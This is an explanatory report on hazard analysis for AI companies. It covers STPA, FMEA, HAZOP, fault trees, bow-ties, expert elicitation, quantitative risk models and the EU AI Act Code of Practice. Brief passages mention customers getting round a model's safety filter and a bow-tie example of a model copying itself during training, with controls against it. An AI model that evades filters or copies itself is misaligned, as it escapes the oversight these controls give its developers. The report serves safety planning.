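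In the first stage, the analyst lists losses and hazards. In the example from the first section, the loss is patients going untreated, and the hazard is a model in public use that gives out working instructions for attacking hospital networks. Leveson and Thomas suggest keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards, since gaps are harder to spot in a long one. The analyst then restates each hazard as a constraint. Here, the constraint is that a model in public use must not give out such instructions. A further constraint is that if the model does give them out, the company must be able to notice and stop it.

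The second stage is to draw a diagram, which Leveson and Thomas call a control structure. Controllers go above whatever they control. Downward arrows show orders and decisions, known as control actions, and upward arrows show feedback about what is happening below. According to Dobbe, a controller needs a goal, the power to act, a way of observing the process, and a working idea of how the process behaves. The analyst can fill in most of this for the invented company by asking what each group has to know and how it would find out.

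| Controller | What it can do | What it has to know | How it finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release board | Authorise or withdraw a release | Whether the version it is about to release is safe behind its filter | The evaluation team's report and the monitoring team's alerts |
| Evaluation team | Test a version and approve or reject it | Which version the company intends to release | The engineers who train the model hand over a copy |
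| Monitoring team | Block customers and alert the board | How people are using the current version | Records of use |

An arrow on the diagram shows only that a channel exists. Leveson and Thomas stress that it does not imply obedience, so the recipient may ignore an order, and a report may arrive late or never.

Drawing the control structure is sometimes enough to expose a problem, such as a controller who has to make a decision without any feedback. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the control structure of a generic AI company from published frameworks, risk reports and laws. Using a method related to STPA and intended for early designs, they found four control actions with no specific owner in the public record, including reporting incidents and pausing or restricting a model's use. They also found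 a named role with authority to widen a model's use inside the company, but none with authority to narrow it. They note that companies may have such people without having published the fact. Even so, these gaps would be hard to notice by reading the frameworks without trying to diagram who controls what.

### Four questions about every decision

In the third stage, the analyst takes each control action in turn and asks whether it could lead to a hazard in any of four ways:

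- The controller does not give it.
- The controller gives it.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or out of order.
- The controller stops it too soon or continues it too long.

The *STPA Handbook* uses an airliner's automatic brakes as a worked example. It is dangerous for the brakes to stay off after landing, come on during a normal take-off, come on too late after touchdown, or release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. Each of these is an unsafe control action, and its description must include the context, because braking is dangerous at some moments and essential at others.

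Applied to the board's decision to authorise a release, the questions could produce these answers.

| Question | An unsafe case of "authorise release" |
|---|---|
| Not given | The board holds back a corrected version while customers are using one with a known weakness in its filter |
| Given | The board authorises a version that engineers have trained further since the evaluation team tested it |
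| Too early, too late or out of order | The board authorises a version before the monitoring team is able to watch its use |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The board leaves its authorisation in force after customers have found a way round the filter |

The first row is easy to miss because people who worry about AI tend to think of holding a model back as the safe choice. An analyst using a checklist headed "Is this model ready for release?" would never be prompted to consider that waiting might be the dangerous option. The last row applies only because this company's authorisations stay in force until the board withdraws them. If an authorisation were a single event, the analyst would mark that box "not applicable" and ask the four questions about a separate action, "withdraw release".

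The second row deliberately describes the actual state of the model, not what the board believes. If the analyst had written that the board authorises the release because it wrongly thinks the tests are up to date, the row would mix the unsafe action with one of its causes. It would also leave out the case where the board knows the tests are old and authorises the release anyway.

Leveson and Thomas would keep the second row, though somebody at the company will probably object that it doesn't matter because the monitoring team would soon notice the problem. STPA is a worst-case method, and in the worst case the backup, here the monitoring team, fails too. Leveson and Thomas add that engineers would not want the first controller to behave dangerously even if the backup were sure to work.

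They also describe the four categories as "provably complete", meaning that there is no fifth way for an order to be unsafe. This guarantee does not cover orders that the analyst left off the diagram, and an analyst can ask the right question without thinking of the dangerous context. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents a tool in which ordinary software creates a blank space for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and a language model fills in the spaces. The software can ensure that no combination is left out, but the quality of the answers depends on the model and on the engineers who check its work.

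### Why would the board do that?

The analyst can turn the second row into a rule: the board must not authorise a version that engineers have trained further since the evaluation team tested it. The board members would all agree to this rule, but they could still break it if they didn't know that training had continued. In the fourth stage, the analyst therefore looks for causes and produces a set of loss scenarios, which describe how an unsafe control action could come about.

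Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons why a controller might act unsafely. If the controller is a machine, it may physically break down. It may follow a bad procedure, or receive a dangerous order from another controller. Or it may have a false picture of the situation, which they call a flawed process model. The analyst also has to consider correct orders that are not carried out properly. For instance, the board could authorise the version that the evaluation team tested, but an engineer could upload a different one.

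The company may have released a retrained model behind a filter tested on an earlier version because its board had a false picture of what was tested. In one scenario, the engineers give the evaluation team a copy of the model and keep training the original during the two weeks of testing so that its answers read better. The company requires them to report any change that might give the model new abilities, and they reasonably decide that better prose isn't one. The evaluation team sends the board a truthful report that identifies the model by its product name, without a version number. The board assumes the report describes the model it is about to release, and authorises the release.

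Leveson and Thomas insist that a scenario involving missing feedback must explain why the feedback is missing. "The board had out-of-date information" is correct, but it doesn't identify anything to fix. In this case, the feedback is missing for two reasons. First, the engineers have no channel for telling the evaluation team about changes after the handover, so the diagram lacks an arrow for that feedback. Second, the company's reporting rule covers new abilities, but the board needs to know whether the old test results still apply.

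The scenario is invented, but analysts who have applied STPA to AI have found similar ones. Across their cases, Rismani and colleagues repeatedly found scenarios in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the existing safeguards. They regard these as a new class because engineers have traditionally applied STPA to machines whose abilities stay fixed. Missing feedback between teams was also common. One of the eight hazards Carlucci and colleagues list for their generic company is that the safeguards do not match what the deployed model can do. Both groups worked out these possibilities from how the systems were organised. Their findings make the release scenario plausible but don't show how often companies release untested versions.

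Beginners tend to find this stage the hardest, because "why might this happen?" is a much more open question than the four questions in the previous stage. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, set out a more formal procedure to help new practitioners who get stuck and to let reviewers look for gaps. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, wrote prompts about the specific ways AI can cause a controller, a sensor or a controlled process to go wrong. Their prompts cover a simple loop with one controller. They leave systems of several AI agents, and models that modify their own training, to future work.

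### From a scenario to a requirement and its evidence

The scenario leads to a more useful requirement than "the board must not authorise untested versions". The company's release system must refuse any version unless the evaluation team has tested and approved that exact version with that exact filter. The engineers must also tell the evaluation team about every change they make after the handover, even if they don't expect it to add abilities.

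The company can use digital fingerprints to check that the model and filter it releases are exactly the ones it evaluated. A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a set of files, and it changes if anybody alters them. The evaluation team records the fingerprints of the model and the filter in its report. Before a release, the system calculates them again and compares them with those in the report.

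To check that the company meets the requirement, an outsider could start with its release records and confirm that the fingerprints match for each release, without seeing the model. But the records might match only because nobody retrained a model late in the process that year. So the company should also test the rule by submitting a slightly retrained copy and confirming that the system rejects it. To check the reporting duty, an auditor could compare the log of training runs with the notices the evaluation team received.

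This evidence would show that the evaluation team had tested the right version, but not that the tests were good. The quality of the tests depends on another control action, the team's decision to approve a version, which needs its own four questions.

A strict rule would also delay harmless improvements and urgent corrections, because every small change would require another two weeks of testing. A delayed correction is the danger in the first row of the table. The company would probably let the evaluation team exempt a change after writing down why the old results still apply. "Grant an exemption" is a new control action, so the analyst returns to the third stage. An exemption would be unsafe if, for example, the change did affect the filter. The team might grant one anyway because the launch date was close.

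The analysis produces a written chain that links the fingerprint check to the loss it is meant to prevent. The check addresses a scenario that explains how an unsafe control action could occur. That action can lead to a hazard, and the hazard can lead to a loss. An engineer who finds the check a nuisance three years later can look up why it exists before asking to remove it. A developer could also build a safety case on this chain.

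### Mylius's demonstration on an AI company

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius applied the method to a company that uses an AI model for its own research without knowing how far to trust it. He listed 18 hazards and concentrated on one. He found many unsafe control actions and traced four to their causes, choosing them for variety rather than severity. Some causes were technical, others human or organisational.

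Mylius analysed a situation for which other researchers had already published a sketch of a safety case, and he reports finding factors that would strengthen the sketch if it addressed them. This is an easy test to pass, since the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. There was also no comparison group, as the previous section noted. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have led to similar findings, and he recommends that companies run a pilot and compare the results with those of their current techniques.

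The demonstration has another limitation, which matters more for the previous section's criticism of AI companies. Mylius assumed that someone had already identified the 18 hazards through threat modelling. He therefore showed that STPA can find causes of listed hazards, but much of the criticism is about risks that companies never list.

STPA helps somewhat with those. If an unsafe control action leads to something bad that no listed hazard covers, Leveson and Thomas tell the analyst to consider adding a hazard. In the invented example, an analyst working on "stopped too soon" might realise that some hospitals use the model to defend their own networks, and that a sudden withdrawal would leave them exposed. The first stage missed this hazard, and it belongs on the list. However, the analyst noticed it because it leads to a loss already named. If nobody thinks of a type of harm as a loss,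 STPA has no separate step for discovering it. Companies that adopted the method would still need another way to look for new types of harm, such as the expert workshops that Meta describes.

### What STPA leaves open

STPA treats the model as a box on the diagram. The analyst considers what goes in, what comes out and who monitors it, so the analysis does not explain how the model works inside. Rismani and colleagues found that developers had little insight into what their models had learned, and little control over it, so they drew their system boundaries around the development and use of a model instead of the model itself. Barrett and colleagues say their prompts do not try to address alignment, the problem of making a model's goals match what people intend. They also leave open whether the approach would apply to AI far more capable than today's.

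This is a bigger problem for AI than for aircraft brakes. Engineers can require that the brakes not come on during take-off, then check the brake controller's program line by line. A company can require that its model not give out attack instructions, but nobody can confirm by reading the model that it will comply. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), it is still an open question whether Leveson's methods need to change for systems that learn from examples instead of following written procedures. For now, a company has to enforce the requirement from outside the model, with filters, tests and monitoring. STPA is well suited to checking whether these measures work together.

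The results also depend on the diagram. If the analyst in the invented example had believed that training stops at the handover, the release scenario would have been impossible in her diagram. Leveson and Thomas advise having experts on the organisation review the diagram, more than once if necessary, since each expert may know only part of the organisation. An error such as labelling an order as feedback does little damage, because the analyst will still ask in the fourth stage what happens when it fails to arrive. Leaving out a team is more serious, because nobody will ask about its decisions. Diagrams also go out of date, since AI companies change their procedures often. Dobbe repeats Leveson's warning that systems tend to drift towards higher risk as people adapt to pressure on time and cost.

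Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts working from the same sources would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They consider this normal for such methods, which in their view are meant to make judgements open to audit, not to remove them. That defence seems fair, but it means that "we carried out an STPA" is a weaker claim than "we weighed the cargo", because any competent person could repeat the weighing and get the same result. *Unsafe at any AUC* warns that the more detailed an analysis is, the more easily people will mistake passing it for being safe.

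Finally, STPA produces no probabilities. Leveson wanted to avoid them, partly because they are hard to estimate accurately for complex systems. Leveson and Thomas say that engineers on real projects often dismiss a hazard as extremely unlikely even though it has plausible causes. This is a strong argument for finishing the search before estimating likelihoods, but a weaker one for never estimating them. A company that has found 200 scenarios and can fix only 20 this year must choose somehow. It can rank scenarios by the severity of the losses they lead to, as Leveson and Thomas suggest, but then an unlikely route to a terrible loss would always come before a likely route to a less serious one. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their findings because the estimates would need records of incidents, alerts and workloads that only the developers have, and they thought numbers from public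 sources would seem more precise than they were.

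## Which other methods exist, and can the risks be given numbers?

STPA doesn't give probabilities, so a company that can't fix every scenario needs other methods to help it choose which ones to fix. Engineers have older methods that produce probabilities, or at least organise the facts needed to estimate them, and AI researchers have begun to adopt these methods.

Koessler and Schuett (2023), writing for GovAI, made an early attempt to sort through these methods in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does at least as well as people at a wide range of mental tasks.) They collected more than 100 techniques from an international standard and from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and selected ten. They expected risk professionals to find the list obvious, and warned that these techniques would not be enough for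 catastrophic risks from AI. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, still describe the use of such methods on frontier AI as comparatively limited.

### Methods that go part by part

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of parts. For each part, the team writes down how it could fail, what would happen next and how anyone would notice. In a common version, the team scores severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 each, then multiplies the scores to rank the failures. In the hospital example, the filter could fail by crashing and letting every request through, or by blocking so many harmless requests that staff loosen it.

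FMEA suits the filter's software and the servers it runs on, but not the model. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that an engineer can assess a power network from the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers, but nobody can easily break a modern AI model into smaller mechanisms. The team could enter "model gives attack instructions" as a failure, but that only restates the hazard. The scoring can also rank a severe failure below a moderate one. A failure with 10 for severity and 2 for each of the other scores gets 40, while a moderate failure with three 4s gets 64.

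A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, starts from what each part of a system should do. The team describes this for one part, such as liquid flowing from the tank to the reactor at a set rate. It then applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than" to that description. For "reverse", the team might ask whether liquid could run back into the tank. The plant team in the first section, which asked the same questions about every part of the plant, was doing a simplified HAZOP.

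The guide words work well for the filter, because every request should pass through it before reaching the model. With "no", the team asks whether a request could reach the model another way. "Less" might reveal that the filter reads only the beginning of a long document, and "late" that it blocks an answer after the customer has read half of it. The guide words are harder to apply to the model itself. Unlike a pipe, which should carry one liquid in one direction, a general-purpose model should answer almost any reasonable request, and a team cannot usefully list the deviations from that.

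Koessler and Schuett cite earlier studies that adapted FMEA and HAZOP to AI, but selected neither. They set aside many techniques designed for hardware because they assumed that hardware failures matter much less for AI catastrophes. They would reconsider if, for example, AI systems became part of critical infrastructure.

### Trees and bow-ties

Fault trees and event trees are the usual way to work out a probability from individual failures. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces their first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

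A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. Causes are joined by an OR gate if any one of them is enough to produce the event, and by an AND gate if all of them are required. Suppose a dangerous request gets past a filter either because the attacker has found the right wording, with probability 0.03, or because retraining has weakened the filter, with probability 0.02. If the causes are independent, the chance that at least one applies is 1 − (0.97 × 0.98), or about 0.05.

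An event tree starts from one event and works forwards. Once the attacker has his instructions, the hospital's defences might fail to stop him one time in ten, and its backups might then fail one time in five. The chance that both fail is 0.02.

This arithmetic is wrong when failures share a cause. If the developer adds a second filter that also misses 5% of dangerous requests, an AND gate gives a combined miss rate of one in 400. But if the developer trained both filters on the same examples, they will tend to miss the same requests, and the true rate could be close to one in 20. Shared causes are common with general-purpose models because their abilities tend to improve together. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that is useful for writing malicious software and therefore probably for hiding it too. Such a model helps the attacker at several steps of the tree.

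Koessler and Schuett thought that fault and event trees might be too simple on their own, because they reduce a catastrophe to straight chains of events that either happen or don't. Attackers also adapt during an attack, and the AI may too. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling these risks to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

A bow-tie diagram puts the unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive controls go between the causes and the event, and reactive controls go between the event and the consequences. In one of Koessler and Schuett's examples, the central event is a model copying itself during training. A preventive control might require several people to authorise access to the hardware, and a reactive one might detect copies automatically. More elaborate versions add the conditions that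 could weaken each control. For the hospital filter, a team might add "retraining".

Bow-ties are quick to draw, and Koessler and Schuett recommend starting with them and keeping STPA for complicated problems. But a bow-tie does not show interactions between controls. If the same three people run the filter and investigate misuse, the diagram shows two barriers, but a problem affecting those three people could disable both. Drawing a bow-tie also tends to record what a team already knows.

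### Asking experts

Trees need probabilities, which for most AI risks have to come from expert judgement. Companies can collect this judgement with the Delphi technique, in which experts separately answer a set of questions and give their reasons. An organiser circulates the answers without names, which makes it easier to disagree with a well-known expert. The experts then revise their own answers, and the process repeats until they agree or stop changing their minds.

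There is reasonable evidence that Delphi works over short periods. According to a review that Koessler and Schuett cite, it usually beats both unstructured group discussion and the average of individual guesses. Koessler and Schuett found only one study of its long-term accuracy, a 30-year forecast about the American mental health profession, in which participants correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 scenarios would happen. That result is encouraging, but those experts could draw on a long history of mental health care, and Koessler and Schuett warn that unprecedented events are especially hard to forecast.

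Suitable experts are scarce for AI, because estimating how much a model helps with a cyberattack requires an understanding of both AI and cyberattacks. Outside experts may also need confidential information that a company won't give them. Delphi can't correct a mistake that all the experts share, and the experts mostly answer the questions that the organiser thought to ask.

| Method | Starts from | Produces | What it tends to miss in a general-purpose model |
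|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | A list of parts | A ranked list of failures | Dangers in which no part breaks, and anything inside the model |
| HAZOP | The intention for each section | Deviations and their causes | Uses too varied for anyone to state an intention |
| Fault tree | An unwanted event | Combinations of causes, with a probability | Shared causes, and causes that nobody drew |
| Event tree | A first event | Possible sequences, with probabilities | Attackers or models that adapt partway through |
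| Bow-tie | A central event | A picture of the controls around it | Interactions between controls |
| Delphi | Questions for experts | Estimates with reasons | Questions that nobody asked, and shared blind spots |

### A worked calculation

Suppose the developer in the hospital example wants to know how often its model will contribute to a major loss through computer intrusion. It expects criminals to try to use the model for intrusion 50 times a year. Each time, there is a 0.1 chance that the model can give material help, a 0.05 chance that the safeguards miss the request, and a 0.02 chance that the attack then causes a major loss. The last two figures come from the trees above.

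50 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.005

The developer should therefore expect 0.005 major losses a year, or one every 200 years. If it has decided to accept no more than 0.01 a year, or one every 100 years, the model passes.

But all three probabilities are partly guesswork. The table shows what happens if they are all wrong by a factor of three in the same direction.

| Estimate | Model can help | Safeguards miss | Attack causes major loss | Expected losses a year |
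|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.033 | 0.017 | 0.0067 | about 0.0002 |
| Central | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| High | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.135 |

Multiplied together, the three errors change the estimate by a factor of 27 in either direction. The high estimate is one major loss every seven years, more than 13 times the rate the developer says it will accept, and the low estimate is one about every 5,000 years. A developer could reasonably defend any of the three probabilities in the bottom row.

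The table shows an extreme case, because independent errors would partly cancel. If the errors were independent, a comparable range would be about a factor of seven each way, and the high estimate would be roughly 0.034, which still fails. But the developer has little reason to assume independence. If it has underestimated the model's hacking skill, it has probably underestimated both how often the model can help and how often the attack succeeds.

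Now suppose the developer has overlooked a route: another company sells access to the same model through its own service, which has no filter. Criminals try this service ten times a year, with the same chances of getting material help and of causing a major loss.

10 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.02 = 0.02

This route alone is twice the tolerance and brings the total to 0.025. Better estimates of the original three probabilities would not have revealed it. If the developer had spent a year testing its filter and revised the miss rate from 0.05 to 0.048, its total would still have been wrong because it left out this route. To find the route, somebody has to ask whether a request can reach the model without passing through the filter, which is a question the HAZOP guide word "no" prompts. Developers therefore have to identify hazards before they quantify the risks.

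### Setting a tolerance

The intrusion example assumed a tolerance of 0.01, but real frameworks rarely state one. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies in their study below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, and found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

The standard behind those scores comes from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). Under this framework, each company would first state the level of risk it commits not to exceed, preferably as a probability and a severity over a period of time. Where severity is hard to measure, the company can describe a scenario and limit its probability. One example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure.

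A company can't measure that probability directly, so Campos and colleagues translate it into two things that a company can measure. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking ability. A key control indicator is a proxy for how well the safeguards work, such as the share of dangerous requests that get past a filter. Each has a threshold, and if the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must reach the control threshold. If they can't, the company stops development until they can.

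Any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third. In the intrusion example, before anyone notices the overlooked route, a tolerance of 0.01 allows the filter to miss one dangerous request in ten. If a better model raises the chance of material help from 0.1 to 0.4, the filter may miss only one in 40. Neither limit keeps the risk within the tolerance once the overlooked route is counted, because requests on that route bypass the filter and even a perfect filter would leave a risk of 0.02.

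Existing capability thresholds have the same "if-then" form, but Campos and colleagues add a risk tolerance and a risk model that connects the safeguard to it. In an example they label fictional, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, requires a particular level of security to keep the risk of causing $500 million in damage below 1% a year. They say that such links are still hard to establish.

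Campos and colleagues also describe the tolerance as a budget that a company divides among different abilities. If the 0.01 in the intrusion example had to cover every kind of major loss, the central estimate for intrusion would use up half of it, leaving the other half for all other risks, including biological weapons.

Campos and colleagues would ideally have regulators set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for American aircraft. Under its rules, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Until regulators do the same for AI, they want companies to state their own figures, consult the public and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. A company could choose a tolerance that its current model already meets, but outsiders would at least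 have a figure to object to.

### Attempts to put numbers on AI risk

The nuclear and space industries built probabilistic risk assessment around fault and event trees. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted it to AI by asking assessors to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as one per order of magnitude, instead of giving exact probabilities. The range in the intrusion example covers almost three orders of magnitude, so an assessor would have to mark several bands to reflect it.

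Their method also includes a search for hazards. Assessors work through a list of a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace how these could lead to harm and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A team that examined access properly would have a fair chance of finding the unfiltered service. However, the method produces a great many scenarios, and SaferAI, which has a competing method, calls the choice "potentially overwhelming".

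SaferAI's method is more quantitative. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk by multiplying the frequency of attempts, the probability that the whole sequence of steps succeeds, and the harm. They first estimate the risk without AI, then ask experts how it would change if attackers had a model able to solve a given test task. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. A computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges to produce a spread of possible totals.

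*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied this to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by powerful states. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, which alone required up to 50 estimates from each of them. For the other eight, the team used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, told to answer as five different invented experts.

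In seven of the nine scenarios, the modelled risk was higher with the AI available in October 2025 than without AI. The estimates rose significantly further for a future AI that could do every task in the two tests the team used. In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, the risk appeared to fall. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. They also tended to give narrower ranges than the original estimates, which cut off the worst outcomes and lowered the average. The apparent fall may therefore be due more to how the simulated experts made their estimates than to a real drop in risk.

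Human and simulated experts who answered the same questions gave probabilities that differed by about 6% on average. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' answers were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the two groups' results for how much AI increases the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human answers weren't fully reliable either. One person's figure with AI was a third of the starting figure without it, apparently because they had ignored the starting figure.

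The omissions affect the estimates in both directions. Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers could use the AI without any safeguards and did not model defenders' responses in detail, so their figures may be too high. But they say their method probably underestimates rare, very large losses. For simplicity, they also set to zero the "leak" term that engineers often add to a gate to represent causes nobody has modelled, while accepting that they had not included every path. In the intrusion example, the unfiltered service would belong in that term.

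The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. In one check of the starting figures, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer. He objected to all three, which suggests that experts can catch gross errors, although he was only one reviewer.

Murray and colleagues also describe a study by Rodriguez and others that avoids some of these problems by estimating the resources an attacker needs. It used more than 12,000 incidents to identify the steps that take at least a tenth of those resources, then measured how much AI reduces the amount each step requires. A defender can use the results to decide which step to protect, but a regulator can't compare them with a risk tolerance expressed in deaths or dollars.

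### Are the numbers worth having?

The strongest objections come from people who work on the problem. Jackson and colleagues, several of whom build risk models, drew on a workshop with 22 experts. Participants doubted that the data could support detailed models, and the paper warns that extra detail may give a false sense of accuracy. Doubling the number of uncertain quantities in a model from five to ten raises the number of pairs that might be related from ten to 45. Most current models treat the quantities as independent, which the paper says is rarely justified.

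Nobody can properly check the results either. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but the AI catastrophes in question have not happened. Some weak checks exist; for example, Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years limits how high an estimate of the risk of such attacks can plausibly be. But this is little help in estimating the risk from future models, which will have new capabilities.

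Multiplying probability by severity doesn't work for the worst outcomes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, observes that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. Any nonzero probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so the result can't distinguish a good safeguard from a useless one. Limiting the probability of a named scenario, as Campos and colleagues suggest, avoids this problem, but someone still has to estimate the probability.

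One argument for using numbers is that companies accept some level of risk when they release a model, whether or not they state it. Campos and colleagues argue that developers currently set their risk tolerance through their choice of safeguards, and that most outsiders can't tell what that tolerance is. Unless a company states its limit, nobody can show that the company has exceeded it or notice when it changes. Numbers also make predictions easier to test. Almost any outcome is consistent with a claim that AI will "significantly" increase the damage from cybercrime, but if a company predicts a tenfold increase and the yearly figures barely change, its risk model needs correcting. Even Koessler and Schuett, who gave priority to qualitative techniques because the likelihoods are so hard to estimate, thought that companies should at least try to quantify them.

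Both sides have a point, because comparing risks requires less accuracy than checking them against a limit. In the intrusion example, the unfiltered service accounts for four times as much risk as the developer's own. That ratio doesn't depend on the chance of material help or the chance of a major loss, because those figures are the same for both routes and cancel out. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that it should deal with the other company first, without knowing whether the total risk is 0.002 or 0.2. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about models that disagree on the total damage but rank the possible remedies in the same order.

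Declaring a model safe enough is different because it depends on the total risk. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods give something like a lower bound, since they cover only some possible scenarios, whereas a safety limit calls for conservative assumptions and an upper bound. A developer that reports only 0.005 against a tolerance of 0.01 has therefore not shown that it meets the tolerance, even if it has found every route.

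The developer could do better by using the high estimates for the two figures it can't measure, 0.3 and 0.06, and working out how good the filter would have to be. The filter could miss no more than about one attack in 90. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer would need to test it with about 270 independent, realistic attacks and find no misses. The test is feasible, but real attackers would look for requests that the testers had not tried, and the developer would have to repeat the test whenever it retrained the model.

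## What do laws in Europe and the United States require?

Some of this work is now a legal duty. Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce severe risks, and since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish how they manage such risks. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. All of these laws let developers choose their methods. They differ more in which harms they cover and how much a regulator can see.

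### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest duties for developers of general-purpose models are in Article 55, which applies only to models with "systemic risk". Such a risk must come specifically from the most advanced capabilities and be able to spread at scale. It must also significantly affect the European market, through a model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

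The developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. One analysis on artificialintelligenceact.eu cites estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations within a few years, and urges the European Commission to update the figure or consider what models can do.

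Article 55 doesn't explain how to assess a risk, but developers can turn to the Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission endorsed it. Developers that follow the Code can use it to help show that they comply with the Act, although adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to the chapter. Those that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance some other way.

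In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are not on the list. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the Code could meaningfully improve AI safety if developers adopted it widely. Most of the leading American developers have adopted it, but the Chinese ones have not.

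### From a framework to a report

Suppose the developer in the hospital example signs the Code and prepares to release its model. It writes a framework describing how it assesses and reduces systemic risks, who is responsible, and how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest risk level any of them has reached so far, and state its assumptions. It finishes the framework at least two weeks before release and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. After release, it reviews the framework at least once a year.

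Next, the company identifies the risks. Four are compulsory, including cyberattacks and loss of control. The company must also compile its own list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's examples range from major accidents to concentration of power and "non-human welfare". The company then considers where each risk could come from, using a list of 37 possible sources: 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies such as "lawlessness", and 13 features of a model's release and surroundings.

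Two of the 37 sources would help in the hospital example. "Vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" should prompt the team to consider its filter, and "release and distribution strategies" should prompt it to consider the other company that sells access to the same model with no filter. But the identification measure does not require a written answer for each source, so an outsider could not tell from the finished list whether the team had considered either source.

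For each identified risk, the company develops scenarios, in whatever number and detail is "appropriate". It then analyses the risk by gathering background information, testing the model, setting out the ways the harm could happen, and estimating its likelihood and severity. The testing must include some open-ended exploration for unexpected behaviour, which gives the company a modest chance of finding a risk that it had not listed.

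The company then decides whether to go ahead. It writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, usually measurable tiers of model capability, and must justify how these keep each identified risk and the overall risk acceptable. It has to allow a safety margin for uncertainty, including uncertainty about the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company that had missed hazards before, and had kept a record of them, would therefore have a reason to leave a wider margin. If the risks are not acceptable, the company may not proceed until it has added safeguards and repeated the identification, analysis and decision steps.

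Finally, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report by the day of release. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim version first and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The report has to justify the decision, describe how the company looked for risks beyond the compulsory four, and compare the risks with and without safeguards. It also includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples from each test. The Office receives the report without redactions, except those required by national security law. The company publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

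The Model Report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the company's justification would no longer hold. If the developer in the hospital example had listed retraining as one of these conditions, it would have had to repeat the assessment before releasing the changed model. Otherwise, its duty would have depended on whether the model's capabilities or propensities had changed "materially". Engineers who only wanted better-worded answers could easily decide that the change was not material. This part of the Code therefore works best for a company that has already identified the hazard.

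### Does the Code name a method?

Under the Code, identification means "following a structured process to identify the systemic risks stemming from the model". The glossary already defines a process as "a structured set of actions", so calling the process "structured" adds little. The measure itself is more informative because it sets out an order of work, in which developers compile possible risks, analyse their nature and sources, and then decide which ones are systemic. Several developers' published accounts of their own practice contain less detail than this.

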